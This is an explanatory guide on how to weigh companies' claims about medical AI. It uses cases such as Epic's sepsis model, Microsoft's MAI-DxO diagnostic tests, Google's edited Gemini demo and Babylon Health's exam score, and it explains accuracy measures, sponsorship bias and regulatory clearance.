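# How to Weigh Companies' Claims About What Their AI Can Do: Lessons from Medicine

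## What companies claim about their AI, and why the claims need weighing

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) to hospitals describe it in press releases, product sheets, demonstrations and partnership announcements, but hospitals that test it can get quite different results. Epic Systems, whose software is used by 56% of US hospitals and health systems, reported a score of 76–83% for a tool that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Researchers at Michigan Medicine tested the tool on close to 40,000 hospitalizations there and measured 63%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two groups had defined sepsis and its onset differently.

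A vendor claim is a statement about what an AI system does or will do, made by the company that makes or sells it. Hospitals, regulators and forecasters often have to act on such claims before anyone else has tested the product. They therefore apply a discount, the amount by which they lower a claimed figure or probability before relying on it. Medicine is a good place to learn how large the discount should be, because hospitals, auditors, regulators and clinical trial researchers have checked many claims there. Some held up, and a reader who discounts too much will turn down tools that work.

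### Four kinds of claim

A company claims *test performance* when it reports that its system scored well in the company's own test, as Epic did with its figure of 76–83%. It claims *performance elsewhere* when it says the system works at other sites, for instance that software that finds lung nodules on one hospital's scans will also find them on scans from another hospital's machines. It claims *routine use* when it announces, for example, that radiologists at 200 hospitals read their scans with its software every day. It claims *benefit* when it says the system improves results for patients, for instance that fewer people die of sepsis in hospitals that switch the alerts on.

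Any of these claims can be true while the next one is false. A model may do well on the records its makers had and badly at a hospital with older patients, different scanners or different record-keeping. It may be accurate everywhere and still go unused. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, note that adoption remains limited although many products are on sale, and list the obstacles: data privacy, poor fit with existing systems, unclear return on investment and, most of all, doubt about clinical value. A partnership announcement is even weaker evidence, since IBM's Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center began with one and never reached routine care. And doctors may use a tool daily without any patient doing better, because the alert comes after they have acted or because earlier treatment makes no difference to the illness.

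The order is logical rather than chronological. Hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's tool when the Michigan team published its result, so wide use is poor evidence that a product performs well outside the company's test.

Far fewer published studies of radiology AI measure benefit to patients than measure accuracy. Antonissen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 radiology AI products on the European market in March 2023. They found at least one paper for 66% of the products, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. Only 31% had evidence of anything beyond technical or diagnostic accuracy, and some of that evidence came from studies that only compared radiologists' readings with and without the software. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* covers a narrower market, 16 products for lung nodules, and includes 60 studies. Of the studies, 42 measured diagnostic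 accuracy, one measured an effect on treatment, and none measured what happened to patients.

### The accuracy figures

Vendors mostly report test performance in a few standard measures, which can be defined using one hypothetical group of patients. Suppose 1,000 patients enter a hospital, 100 of them have sepsis, and a tool sends alerts as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
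| Alert | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alert | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis that the system flags, which is 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis that it does not flag, which is 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which is 80 of 170, or 47%. So more than half of the alerts are false, even though the sensitivity and specificity look good.

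Positive predictive value also depends on how common the illness is. In a hospital where only 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a tool with the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity catches 16 of them and raises 98 false alarms. Only 16 of its 114 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of 14%. A vendor could truthfully quote the same sensitivity and specificity to both hospitals.

Most tools of this sort give each patient a risk score, and someone sets the threshold for an alert. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented group contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one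 ill and one healthy patient, and an AUROC of 0.80 means that the ill patient has the higher score in 72,000 of them (a tie counts as half). Epic's 76–83% was an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. That is neither the share of patients whom the tool diagnoses correctly nor the share of alerts that are right, though people often read it as one of these.

All of these figures describe the patients in the test. The usual way to check a claim of performance elsewhere is external validation, which tests a model on patients from places or times that its makers did not use to build it. Many products on the market have no published external validation. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* reports that 42% of 26 products with regulatory approval had a peer-reviewed paper describing one, and that about two thirds of the studies that gave scanner details used images from a single scanner platform.

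### Why claims run high without anyone lying

A company can publish only accurate figures and still lead readers to overestimate its AI, because it chooses which figures to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks AI chatbots by users' votes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would still be, on average, about two standard errors above the true value. A medical vendor produces the same effect if it tests its model at six hospitals and puts only the two best results in its brochure.

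The company also chooses the test. For example, when a model updates its prediction many times during a hospital stay, the evaluator has to decide whether to score each patient once or every prediction separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) scored the second version of Epic's model both ways on the same hospitalizations. The AUROC was 0.86 using each patient's highest prediction before sepsis began, which is the common method, and 0.62 counting every prediction separately. Neither method is wrong, but a company selling the model has a reason to report the higher figure.

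The choice of comparison matters as much, because a product looks better beside a weak rival or none at all. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 131 studies of 36 products that analyse images of the eye. Only 8% of the studies compared two or more products head to head, and just 38% were independent of the manufacturer. In radiology, Antonissen and colleagues counted 45% of the newer papers as independent.

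Companies have a financial reason to choose flattering figures. A good figure can bring in customers and investors immediately, while an inflated one hurts the company only later, if a hospital checks it. The people who choose the figures have usually worked on the product for years and believe in it, so they probably tend to favor it when a decision is close.

### How large the effect is in drug and device research

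The best measured parallel comes from research on drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) is a review from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that were not. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. This difference is real, but far too small to justify disbelieving sponsored research altogether.

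The reviewers could not attribute the bias to poor methods. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means hiding from participants or researchers who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83). A buyer who relies on a checklist of study quality will therefore miss much of the problem. Lisa Bero, the senior author, and her colleagues pointed instead to decisions made before the checklist applies, such as how a sponsor frames the question and designs the study, according to the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017).

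Psychiatric drugs look substantially more effective in trials paid for by their own makers. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of exactly the same pairs of drugs under different sponsors, so the gap can't be explained by companies funding trials of better products. In one example from the research, reported by ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker alone had funded, and in one of three with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much, but the wider dataset shows the same pattern. Oostrom attributes an important part of the gap to publication bias, the tendency of unwelcome results to go unpublished, and suggests that pre-registration (announcing a trial and its measures before it starts) may overcome it.

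It is less clear whether industry funding favors the product as much in AI studies as in drug and device studies. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pools studies of software that finds broken bones on X-rays. Sensitivity was 0.94 in four studies with industry funding and 0.89 in eleven without, while specificity was 0.86 with funding and 0.90 without. The confidence intervals overlap, and an equally good product with a lower alert threshold would also show higher sensitivity and lower specificity. The drug and device figures justify starting with a moderate discount for vendor-funded AI results, but not treating every such result as inflated.

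### What holds exaggeration back

Some of this restraint has commercial motives. A firm that sells record systems to the same hospitals for decades loses more from a broken promise than a start-up that needs one more round of investment, partly because hospital managers talk to each other. This is inferred rather than measured, but it is a reason to ask how much a vendor would lose by being wrong.

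The law also discourages some misleading claims. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (EUR-Lex) forbids labels and advertising that may mislead users by claiming functions or properties a device does not have. In the United States, *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), a note by the law firm Goodwin, describes warning letters to companies that had presented a routine regulatory step as official approval. Such rules work best against plainly false statements and are much less useful against a true figure from a test that favors the product.

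Outside testing reveals more, because it can show that a true figure does not hold at other hospitals. It can also favour the vendor. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for Epic's second version across four US health systems, though with many false alerts. The old version's 0.63 would have been far too low an estimate for the new one. But outsiders can only test a claim that is specific enough to be proved wrong, so a stated AUROC for a named condition deserves a smaller discount than "transforms sepsis care".

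### What 510(k) clearance and the CE mark certify

A regulator's decision mainly determines whether a company may sell its product, though vendors often cite it as if it settled what the product can do. In the US, a company can obtain 510(k) clearance by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* contrasts this with premarket approval, which requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness for high-risk devices, though the agency adds that safety and effectiveness also underlie 510(k) reviews. Clearance does not amount to official approval, and under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), a company that implies it does is misbranding its device.

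The CE mark is the manufacturer's own indication that a device meets EU requirements. A Council of the European Union document explains that for devices in the higher risk classes, an independent assessor called a notified body must examine the device first. Manufacturers must supply clinical evidence, but Antonissen and colleagues point out that the public cannot see it. The EU definition of "clinical benefit" also includes a positive effect on how doctors manage patients, so a vendor may correctly claim a clinical benefit without having shown that anyone lives longer or recovers faster.

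So neither mark is proof of benefit in the sense used here. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Three of the 1,357 had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. A search like this can miss studies that do not name the device clearly, and an untested product may still help patients. But even if the true number were ten times as high, a buyer could learn almost nothing about benefit from clearance. The rules may change. In August the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and the EU was debating a reform of its device rules.

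### The order of the work

To weigh a claim, the reader first writes it down precisely and compares the company's test with the use it promises. If the company has demonstrated the product, or says it makes almost no errors, the reader judges what that can show. The reader then adjusts the accuracy figures for the patients and conditions where the product will work, and separately estimates the chance that it reaches routine use and the chance that using it helps patients. Audits, clinicians' reports and independent tests can raise or lower both estimates, and critics' evidence needs the same scrutiny as the vendor's. The reader can then combine all this into a numerical forecast and decide how much evidence to demand before a hospital buys the product, a regulator approves it or a company advertises it.

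## State the claim precisely and compare the test with the promised use

A reader can weigh an announcement only after restating it as a claim that could turn out to be false. "AI beats doctors at diagnosis" is almost impossible to disprove, because some AI system will beat some doctors on some set of cases. A testable claim specifies the system and its version, the task, the patients, the comparison, the measure of success and a date.

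Press releases seldom give all six, so the reader should look for the missing ones in the technical paper behind the release. If the paper doesn't give them either, the reader can ask the company. Nobody can check the claim until the missing information is found, though a gap does not show that the company exaggerated.

It helps to write down two statements, one describing the test the company ran and the other describing the use it promises. The first is usually true, but the test may be weak evidence for the second.

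### Microsoft's diagnostic system, restated

MAI-DxO (the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) is software that makes a language model work through a medical case like a panel of doctors. The model plays five roles: keeping a ranked list of possible illnesses, picking tests, arguing against the leading theory, watching the cost, and checking the panel's work for errors. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), "a rate more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". They also said it reached diagnoses more cost-effectively than physicians.

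The claim lost detail as it spread. Mikhail's (2025) Fortune report, *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases four times...*, kept the ratio in its headline but not the conditions behind it. It also described the system as trained on the US medical licensing exam. King and Nori had mentioned the exam only as an older test on which AI now scores almost perfectly, and Microsoft did not train a model for MAI-DxO, which is software that gives instructions to existing models.

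The technical paper, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, supplies most of what the announcement left out.

| | Announcement | Technical paper |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | MAI-DxO with OpenAI's model o3 | The "ensemble" setting on o3, which runs several panels and combines their answers |
| Task | Diagnose a case step by step | Ask questions and order tests by text, then commit to one diagnosis |
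| Patients | 304 NEJM cases | All 304 for the AI, the 56 newest for the physicians |
| Comparison | 21 practicing physicians from the US and UK | 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists, without search engines, AI or other outside sources |
| Measure | Correct diagnosis | At least 4 out of 5 from an AI judge |
| Date | June 2025 | Cases published from 2017 to 2025 |

The statement about the test then reads: in June 2025, MAI-DxO, running on o3 in its ensemble setting, reached a diagnosis that an AI judge accepted in 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 generalist doctors working without references averaged 19.9% on the 56 newest cases. The wording is clumsy, but a second team with the same cases could prove the claim wrong.

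Rewriting the claim reveals a flaw in the headline ratio, which divides a score on 304 cases by a score on 56. The flaw is harmless here. Nori and colleagues found that AI systems tended to do slightly better on the 56 newest cases than on the full set, so a comparison on the same cases would probably have favored Microsoft a little more.

Naming the version also helps readers separate two good results that the announcement combines. No single version of MAI-DxO was both 85% accurate and cheaper than the physicians. The ensemble setting got 85.5% of cases right but ordered tests worth $7,184 per case at one US health system's prices, about 2.4 times the physicians' $2,963. A different setting, which had a budget, spent about $2,400 per case and got 79.9% right.

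The reader has to supply part of the statement about use, because King and Nori promised no product. They expected AI to give clinicians decision support in complex cases, and they wrote that evidence from real clinics had to come before any wider release. One version might be that, by the end of 2028, a published study of consecutive patients in a hospital emergency department will show a named version of MAI-DxO identifying the confirmed illness at least as often as the doctors on duty, who have their usual resources. The deadline and the threshold are matters of judgment. A forecaster should also decide in advance how to judge the statement if no study appears. As written, it would be false, which is a severe rule because the system might work well without anyone publishing a trial.

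### How Microsoft simulated the patients

Each case began with a summary of two or three sentences. One described a 29-year-old woman admitted with a sore throat, swelling and bleeding around the tonsils. The doctor or the AI then typed questions and ordered specific tests before giving a final diagnosis. A language model that Nori and colleagues named the Gatekeeper held the whole case file, including the answer, and released a finding only on request. If someone ordered a test that the real patient had never had, the Gatekeeper invented a result that fitted the case. In early trials it had replied "Not Available", which hinted to the doctor or AI that they were on the wrong track.

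Another model, the Judge, compared the final diagnosis with the published one and scored it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 meant the core disease was right and treatment would stay largely the same.

Microsoft checked both models. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. In-house physicians also graded 56 of the AI's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. They disagreed with the Judge on five and thought it had been too strict on four of those. So there is little reason to suspect that lenient grading produced the 85.5%.

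The selection of cases is a bigger limitation. The NEJM publishes these cases because they are difficult and instructive, and none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. A system that flagged a possible rare disease in every patient would lose no points for it on such a test, but in a family practice it would lead to needless scans for many people. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives and do not know whether the gains carry over to everyday conditions.

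The test also left out much of the work of getting information from a patient. The Gatekeeper's answers came in clinical language, with no forgotten symptoms or misunderstood questions. Nobody had to notice that a patient looked unwell or feel an enlarged spleen. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, criticized multiple-choice tests on these grounds in a Reuters interview quoted in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," he said. Microsoft's simulation is a real improvement on multiple choice, but it also begins with a summary of the patient's case.

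Simulated replies can influence the result in less obvious ways. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations*, analyzed conversations from a similar test with 957 case reports and seven models. They point out that when a model stops asking questions depends on the model, the simulator's replies and the rules of the exchange, and that overall scores do not separate these influences. Microsoft's Gatekeeper also had access to the diagnosis when it generated fictional results, so these might have pointed to the answer a little more clearly than real tests would. The physicians' review makes a large effect unlikely.

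The test was also artificial for the doctors. They were told to finish as many cases as they could and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The best of them got 41% right. In a hospital, several specialists might work on such a patient for days. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team.

### The advantage under fairer conditions

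Critics made the same points in 2025. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether MAI-DxO was finding rare diseases without showing that it could recognize common ones. Microsoft then ran a test that answers part of the criticism. This time some physicians could use textbooks and online references, and Microsoft added a set of more typical emergency cases. It published the results in *Science* on October 22, 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence*.

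EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the new scores, which the table sets beside those from 2025.

| Test | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, NEJM cases, no references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 66 | 4.3 |
| 2026, NEJM cases, no references | 83% | 22% | 61 | 3.8 |
| 2026, NEJM cases, with references | 83% | 36% | 47 | 2.3 |
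| 2026, emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 | 1.7 |

The AI's own score fell only slightly, from 85.5% to 83%, or about eight of the 304 cases. Its advantage over the doctors shrank a good deal, and most of the fall on the NEJM cases came from letting the doctors look things up, which cut the ratio from 3.8 to 2.3. A reader who had halved the 85% in 2025 out of general suspicion would have been badly wrong. The "four times" claim did need a discount, because it depended on comparing the AI with doctors working under conditions that no hospital would recognize as normal practice.

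Ratios exaggerate the change somewhat. If doctors get 20% right, a perfect system scores five times as high, but if they get 47% right, it scores only 2.1 times as high. The gap in percentage points is less limited by the maximum score, and it also halved, from 66 to 33.

The cases in the emergency row come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of US emergency visits, according to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The ratio is lower there mainly because the physicians scored higher, 47% against 36%, possibly because ordinary cases are easier. The two sets also differ in how much the original records contain and how clear-cut the right answer is, so the drop from 2.3 to 1.7 does not measure the effect of any one change. The emergency result does show that the AI's accuracy was not confined to unusual cases, which was the most serious doubt in 2025.

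The name MAI-DxO refers to different systems in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 result used o3, whereas 凤凰网 reports that the best 2026 results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The newer models did not score higher, perhaps because the hardest NEJM cases limit how well any system can score, or because Microsoft chose a setting that ordered fewer tests. The headline scores are not enough to tell whether either explanation is right.

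A buyer should also ask Microsoft how much of the result comes from its own software. In 2025, o3 scored 78.6% on its own with a minimal prompt, so a hospital could have had most of the accuracy from a model that anyone could rent. The orchestration helped weaker models more, adding 11 points on average, and it cut the cost of tests. In the 2026 data, much of the improvement likewise came from the underlying models, according to 凤凰网.

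The models may also have been trained on the cases, since language models learn from published text. In 2025 Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases hidden from the developers, and most of these had appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones. Models released since then could have been trained on more of the NEJM cases. But researchers need permission to use MIMIC-IV-ED, so its records are much less likely to be in the training data, and the 80% there makes it unlikely that memorization explains most of the score.

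The comparison still did not include specialists. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), a Fox News story, mentioned this near the top, along with the fact that the test was a simulation. Readers of the 2026 coverage were therefore more likely to understand the result than those who saw only the 2025 headlines.

Microsoft plans a study that is closer to the promised use. Patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments, EconoTimes reports. KSL describes the aim as sorting patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms. Microsoft gave no start date. The study will include people with nothing much wrong with them, so researchers can measure false alarms, which they could not do with the NEJM cases.

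### Evidence from real emergency patients

The best support for a strong reading of Microsoft's results comes from a team led by academics. In a 2026 paper in Science, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, which M3 Global Research summarizes, Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

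That is a ratio of 1.2, well below any of Microsoft's. On 76 patients the gap comes to about nine people, so its exact size is uncertain. The result should still count for a lot, because the patients were real and had not been picked for their teaching value, and because o1-preview, which dates from September 2024, is older than every model behind Microsoft's headline figures. If a model that old could match or beat physicians on ordinary emergency charts, then a claim that a late 2026 system can do so on similar charts deserves only a small discount.

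However, the model read charts written by nurses and doctors who had already questioned and examined the patients and decided what to record. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) suggests that such models may give good second opinions, especially early in care when little is known, but recommends treating them as aids until researchers have tested them on new patients as they arrive. MIMIC-IV-ED, the charts Brodeur's team used, and Microsoft's planned study also all come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, and accuracy can fall when a system moves to a new hospital.

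In another study from the same spring, Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that language models were highly accurate on final diagnoses but poorer at differential diagnosis, the listing of illnesses that could explain a patient's symptoms, as HealthDay (2026) reported. Rao's team concluded that the models were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own. These findings do not contradict Microsoft's figures, which cover only the final answer. They matter for a buyer whose doctors would use the tool at the start of a case, when they want the list of possibilities and the final answer is still days away. A reader who recorded the tested task only as "diagnosis" would miss this mismatch between the test and the intended use.

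### When members of the public do the asking

The gap between test and use can be much wider when the user is not a clinician. In a 2026 Nature Medicine study led from the University of Oxford, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems, drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

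| | Chatbots alone | People using the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The models had the knowledge, but participants often didn't tell the chatbot details that mattered, and even when it suggested a relevant condition, they did not always include it in their answer.

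The smaller of the two gaps may matter more. A person who correctly decides to go to hospital has little need to know the name of the illness, and the chatbots alone were right about that decision only a little more than half the time. If a company quoted the 94.9% for a product that tells people whether to seek care, the figure would come from the wrong task as well as the wrong user.

Bean and colleagues also had language models play the participants, and these simulated users did not reproduce the failures of the real ones. This matters for Microsoft's test, where the Gatekeeper, a language model, supplied the patient's side of every conversation. The Gatekeeper is a fair substitute for a complete medical record but a poor one for a frightened person at home. The problem is smaller for a doctor who uses MAI-DxO with a patient in the room, since the doctor knows which details to pass on.

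It is hard to judge how far the result applies to current chatbots. All three models came out in the spring of 2024 and were well behind the best systems by the end of 2026. Some evidence suggests that later models are better at asking for the information they need. In Microsoft's 2025 test on NEJM cases, in which the AI has to ask for every detail, GPT-4o, one of the three, solved 49.3%, and OpenAI's o3, released about a year later, solved 78.6%. A chatbot that asks good questions should lose less when its user leaves things out. But the o3 figure comes from conversations with the Gatekeeper, and the 2026 triage test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health used written cases, so neither test measured how well ordinary people do with a newer model. The gap has probably narrowed since 2024 but probably hasn't closed, and measuring it would require repeating the experiment with current models.

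The participants were also healthy people acting out a script. Someone with real chest pain has more reason to answer carefully and can report details a script leaves out, but may be confused or in denial. It is unclear whether real patients would do better or worse.

### A checklist of mismatches

Suppose a company offers a hospital a chatbot that questions patients at home and advises them whether to come in. The company reports 90% diagnostic accuracy on 200 written cases, twice the score of a group of doctors. Before relying on either figure, the hospital can look for five mismatches between the test and how it plans to use the chatbot.

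- Case selection: who chose the 200 cases, and how many of the patients had nothing serious? If all of them were ill, the 90% is no evidence about false alarms, and with this product every false alarm is a needless trip to hospital.
- Comparator: what could the doctors look up, and how long did they have? The hospital should also ask for a comparison with whatever the chatbot would replace. That is probably a telephone nurse or a web search, and a system can beat a rushed doctor on rare diseases without beating a good nurse on urgency.
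- User: who typed the answers? If the company's staff or another AI model played the patient, the 90% is best read as an upper limit until members of the public have tried the product.
- Missing information: which facts in the written cases would a patient at home not have? Blood results and examination findings are the obvious ones. The company can delete them from the 200 cases and run the test again, which costs very little.
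- Version: which model took the test, which one is for sale, and who can change it after the contract begins? A mismatch here can work in the buyer's favor, since newer models are usually better. The company can show this by running the same cases on the version it is selling.

The size of the largest mismatch between the test and the promised use matters more than the number of mismatches. For this chatbot, the largest mismatch is probably in who uses it, and the hospital would learn more from a trial with a few hundred local patients than from another thousand written cases.

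## Judge a demonstration or a claim of almost no errors

Hospitals usually see a product demonstrated long before they try it on their own patients. In a demonstration, the system is shown on cases that the vendor chose or had access to beforehand. This proves that the system can do the task at least once. For example, one good summary of a week of intensive care is enough to convince someone who doubted that software could write one at all. But a demonstration is very weak evidence of how often the system succeeds, because the vendor decides which attempts the audience sees.

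### Selecting the successful tries

Suppose a system succeeds half the time, and the vendor records five tries and shows the best. The chance that all five fail is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the vendor has about a 97% chance of getting at least one success to show. Even if the system works only one time in ten, the vendor has a 90% chance of getting a usable clip in 22 tries.

Editing helps even more when a video shows several tasks in a row. If a system succeeds half the time on each of six tasks, it completes all six in a single take 1.6% of the time. A vendor who can try each task five times and join the best clips gets a flawless video 83% of the time.

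The same five tries are much more informative if the vendor shows all of them. A system that works half the time succeeds on all five only 3% of the time, while one that works nine times in ten does so 59% of the time. Five successes in five tries are therefore good reason to think the system is the better one. If the vendor shows only the best try, viewers will almost always see a success from either system, so they can hardly tell the two apart.

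### Google's Gemini video

On December 6, 2023, Google introduced its AI model Gemini with a video in which the model appeared to watch a person's hands and chat aloud about what they were doing. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, it identified drawings, interpreted gestures, made up games and spotted a sleight-of-hand trick. The real procedure was slower and involved no conversation. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that Google had confirmed giving Gemini typed prompts and still frames from the footage. TechCrunch described the prompts as carefully tuned, and the trade magazine Assembly wrote that the researchers had edited together successful responses.

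Google had disclosed some of this. It mentioned the shortened sequences in a caption at the start of the video, and the reduced delays and shorter outputs in text below the video that viewers had to click to expand. It also explained the method in a blog post published the same day. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real" apart from some shortening (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*).

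Hsiao's defense is fair about the outputs, which Gemini did produce. The video showed that Gemini could interpret those frames at least once, given a well-chosen prompt. It gave no evidence that the model could follow live video, understand speech or answer without a delay, though a viewer would naturally have believed all three.

The National Advertising Division, a US advertising watchdog, later opened an inquiry, and Google voluntarily unlisted the video, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024).

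Google's products then largely caught up with the video. In December 2024 the company gave developers a version of Gemini that could respond to live audio and video, and by May 2025 anyone with the Gemini app on an Android phone or iPhone could point the camera at something and talk about it. Those releases don't establish how reliably the app would handle the hardest tasks in the video, such as the sleight-of-hand trick. A buyer who thought the video showed a product already on sale in December 2023 would have waited about 17 months. A forecaster who inferred from the editing that the ability was many years away would also have been wrong. An edited video may be better evidence of what a company is working on than of what it can deliver now.

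### Babylon Health's exam score

In June 2018, the British company Babylon Health presented test results for its symptom-assessment chatbot at an event streamed live from the Royal College of Physicians in London. The chatbot scored 81% on questions modeled on the final exam for trainee general practitioners (GPs), nine points above the average pass mark. On a second test of 100 questions that Babylon devised, it scored 80%, while seven primary care doctors scored between 64% and 94%, MobiHealthNews reported. Babylon's founder, Ali Parsa, called the findings "a landmark", according to Medical Xpress (2018).

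The chatbot got its 81% on the first try, according to Digital Journal. If so, Babylon didn't pick the best result from several tries, but its choice of questions might still explain the score. Babylon put together its own paper from publicly available material, as Bicheno (2018) noted in *Medical AI platform claims to be able to match actual doctors*, and did not sit the official exam. Its engineers could have seen such questions while building the system.

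The comparison with doctors was also weaker than it sounded. A pass mark is the lowest acceptable score, so beating it does not show that the chatbot beat the average candidate. On the second test, the chatbot's 80% fell within the doctors' range, but with only 100 questions, chance alone could move that score by about eight points either way. These results are as compatible with a chatbot somewhat worse than a typical GP as they are with Babylon's headline, which Scientific Computing World's *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors* reproduced.

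The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, rebuked the company before the event began. Margaret McCartney, a GP, objected that Babylon's research paper was neither peer-reviewed nor independent, and that doctors had played the patients. The Oxford experiment with members of the public later supported her last objection.

Other companies' language models have since far exceeded Babylon's exam score, with near-perfect results on the US medical licensing exam. Babylon's US business shut down in 2023, and its UK business went into administration and found a new owner. A company can fail for many reasons, so the collapse is poor evidence about the chatbot's accuracy, but it does matter when restating the claim as a forecast. Babylon's 2018 demonstration might have persuaded someone to bet both that an AI system would pass the GP exam by 2025 and that Babylon's system would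 be advising patients safely in 2025, but only the first was a good bet.

### How many clean cases a low error rate needs

Some vendors go beyond showing successes and claim that their product almost never fails. A run of cases without a failure supports this claim, but only up to a limit that depends on the number of cases.

If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, meaning a failure in one doesn't change the chance of failure in another, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would make a run without failures even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

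| Cases checked, no failure | Upper limit by the rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

A system that handles ten cases without error in a sales meeting could therefore still have a failure rate of one in four, even if the vendor did not select the cases. After a hundred cases without error, the rate could still be almost 3%, which would mean about 1,500 failures a year in a hospital that produces 50,000 notes.

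Published studies of AI errors are often small. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, found only two that had counted invented content or errors. One of the two reported no fabricated answers to 60 questions from caregivers. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/60, or 5%. The true rate may be much lower, but 60 questions are too few to rule out a rate as high as 5%.

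The rule also assumes that the test cases resemble those in actual use, and that someone would have noticed a failure. When errors are hard to spot, people may report none only because they didn't look closely enough.

### Pieces Technologies' "severe hallucination rate"

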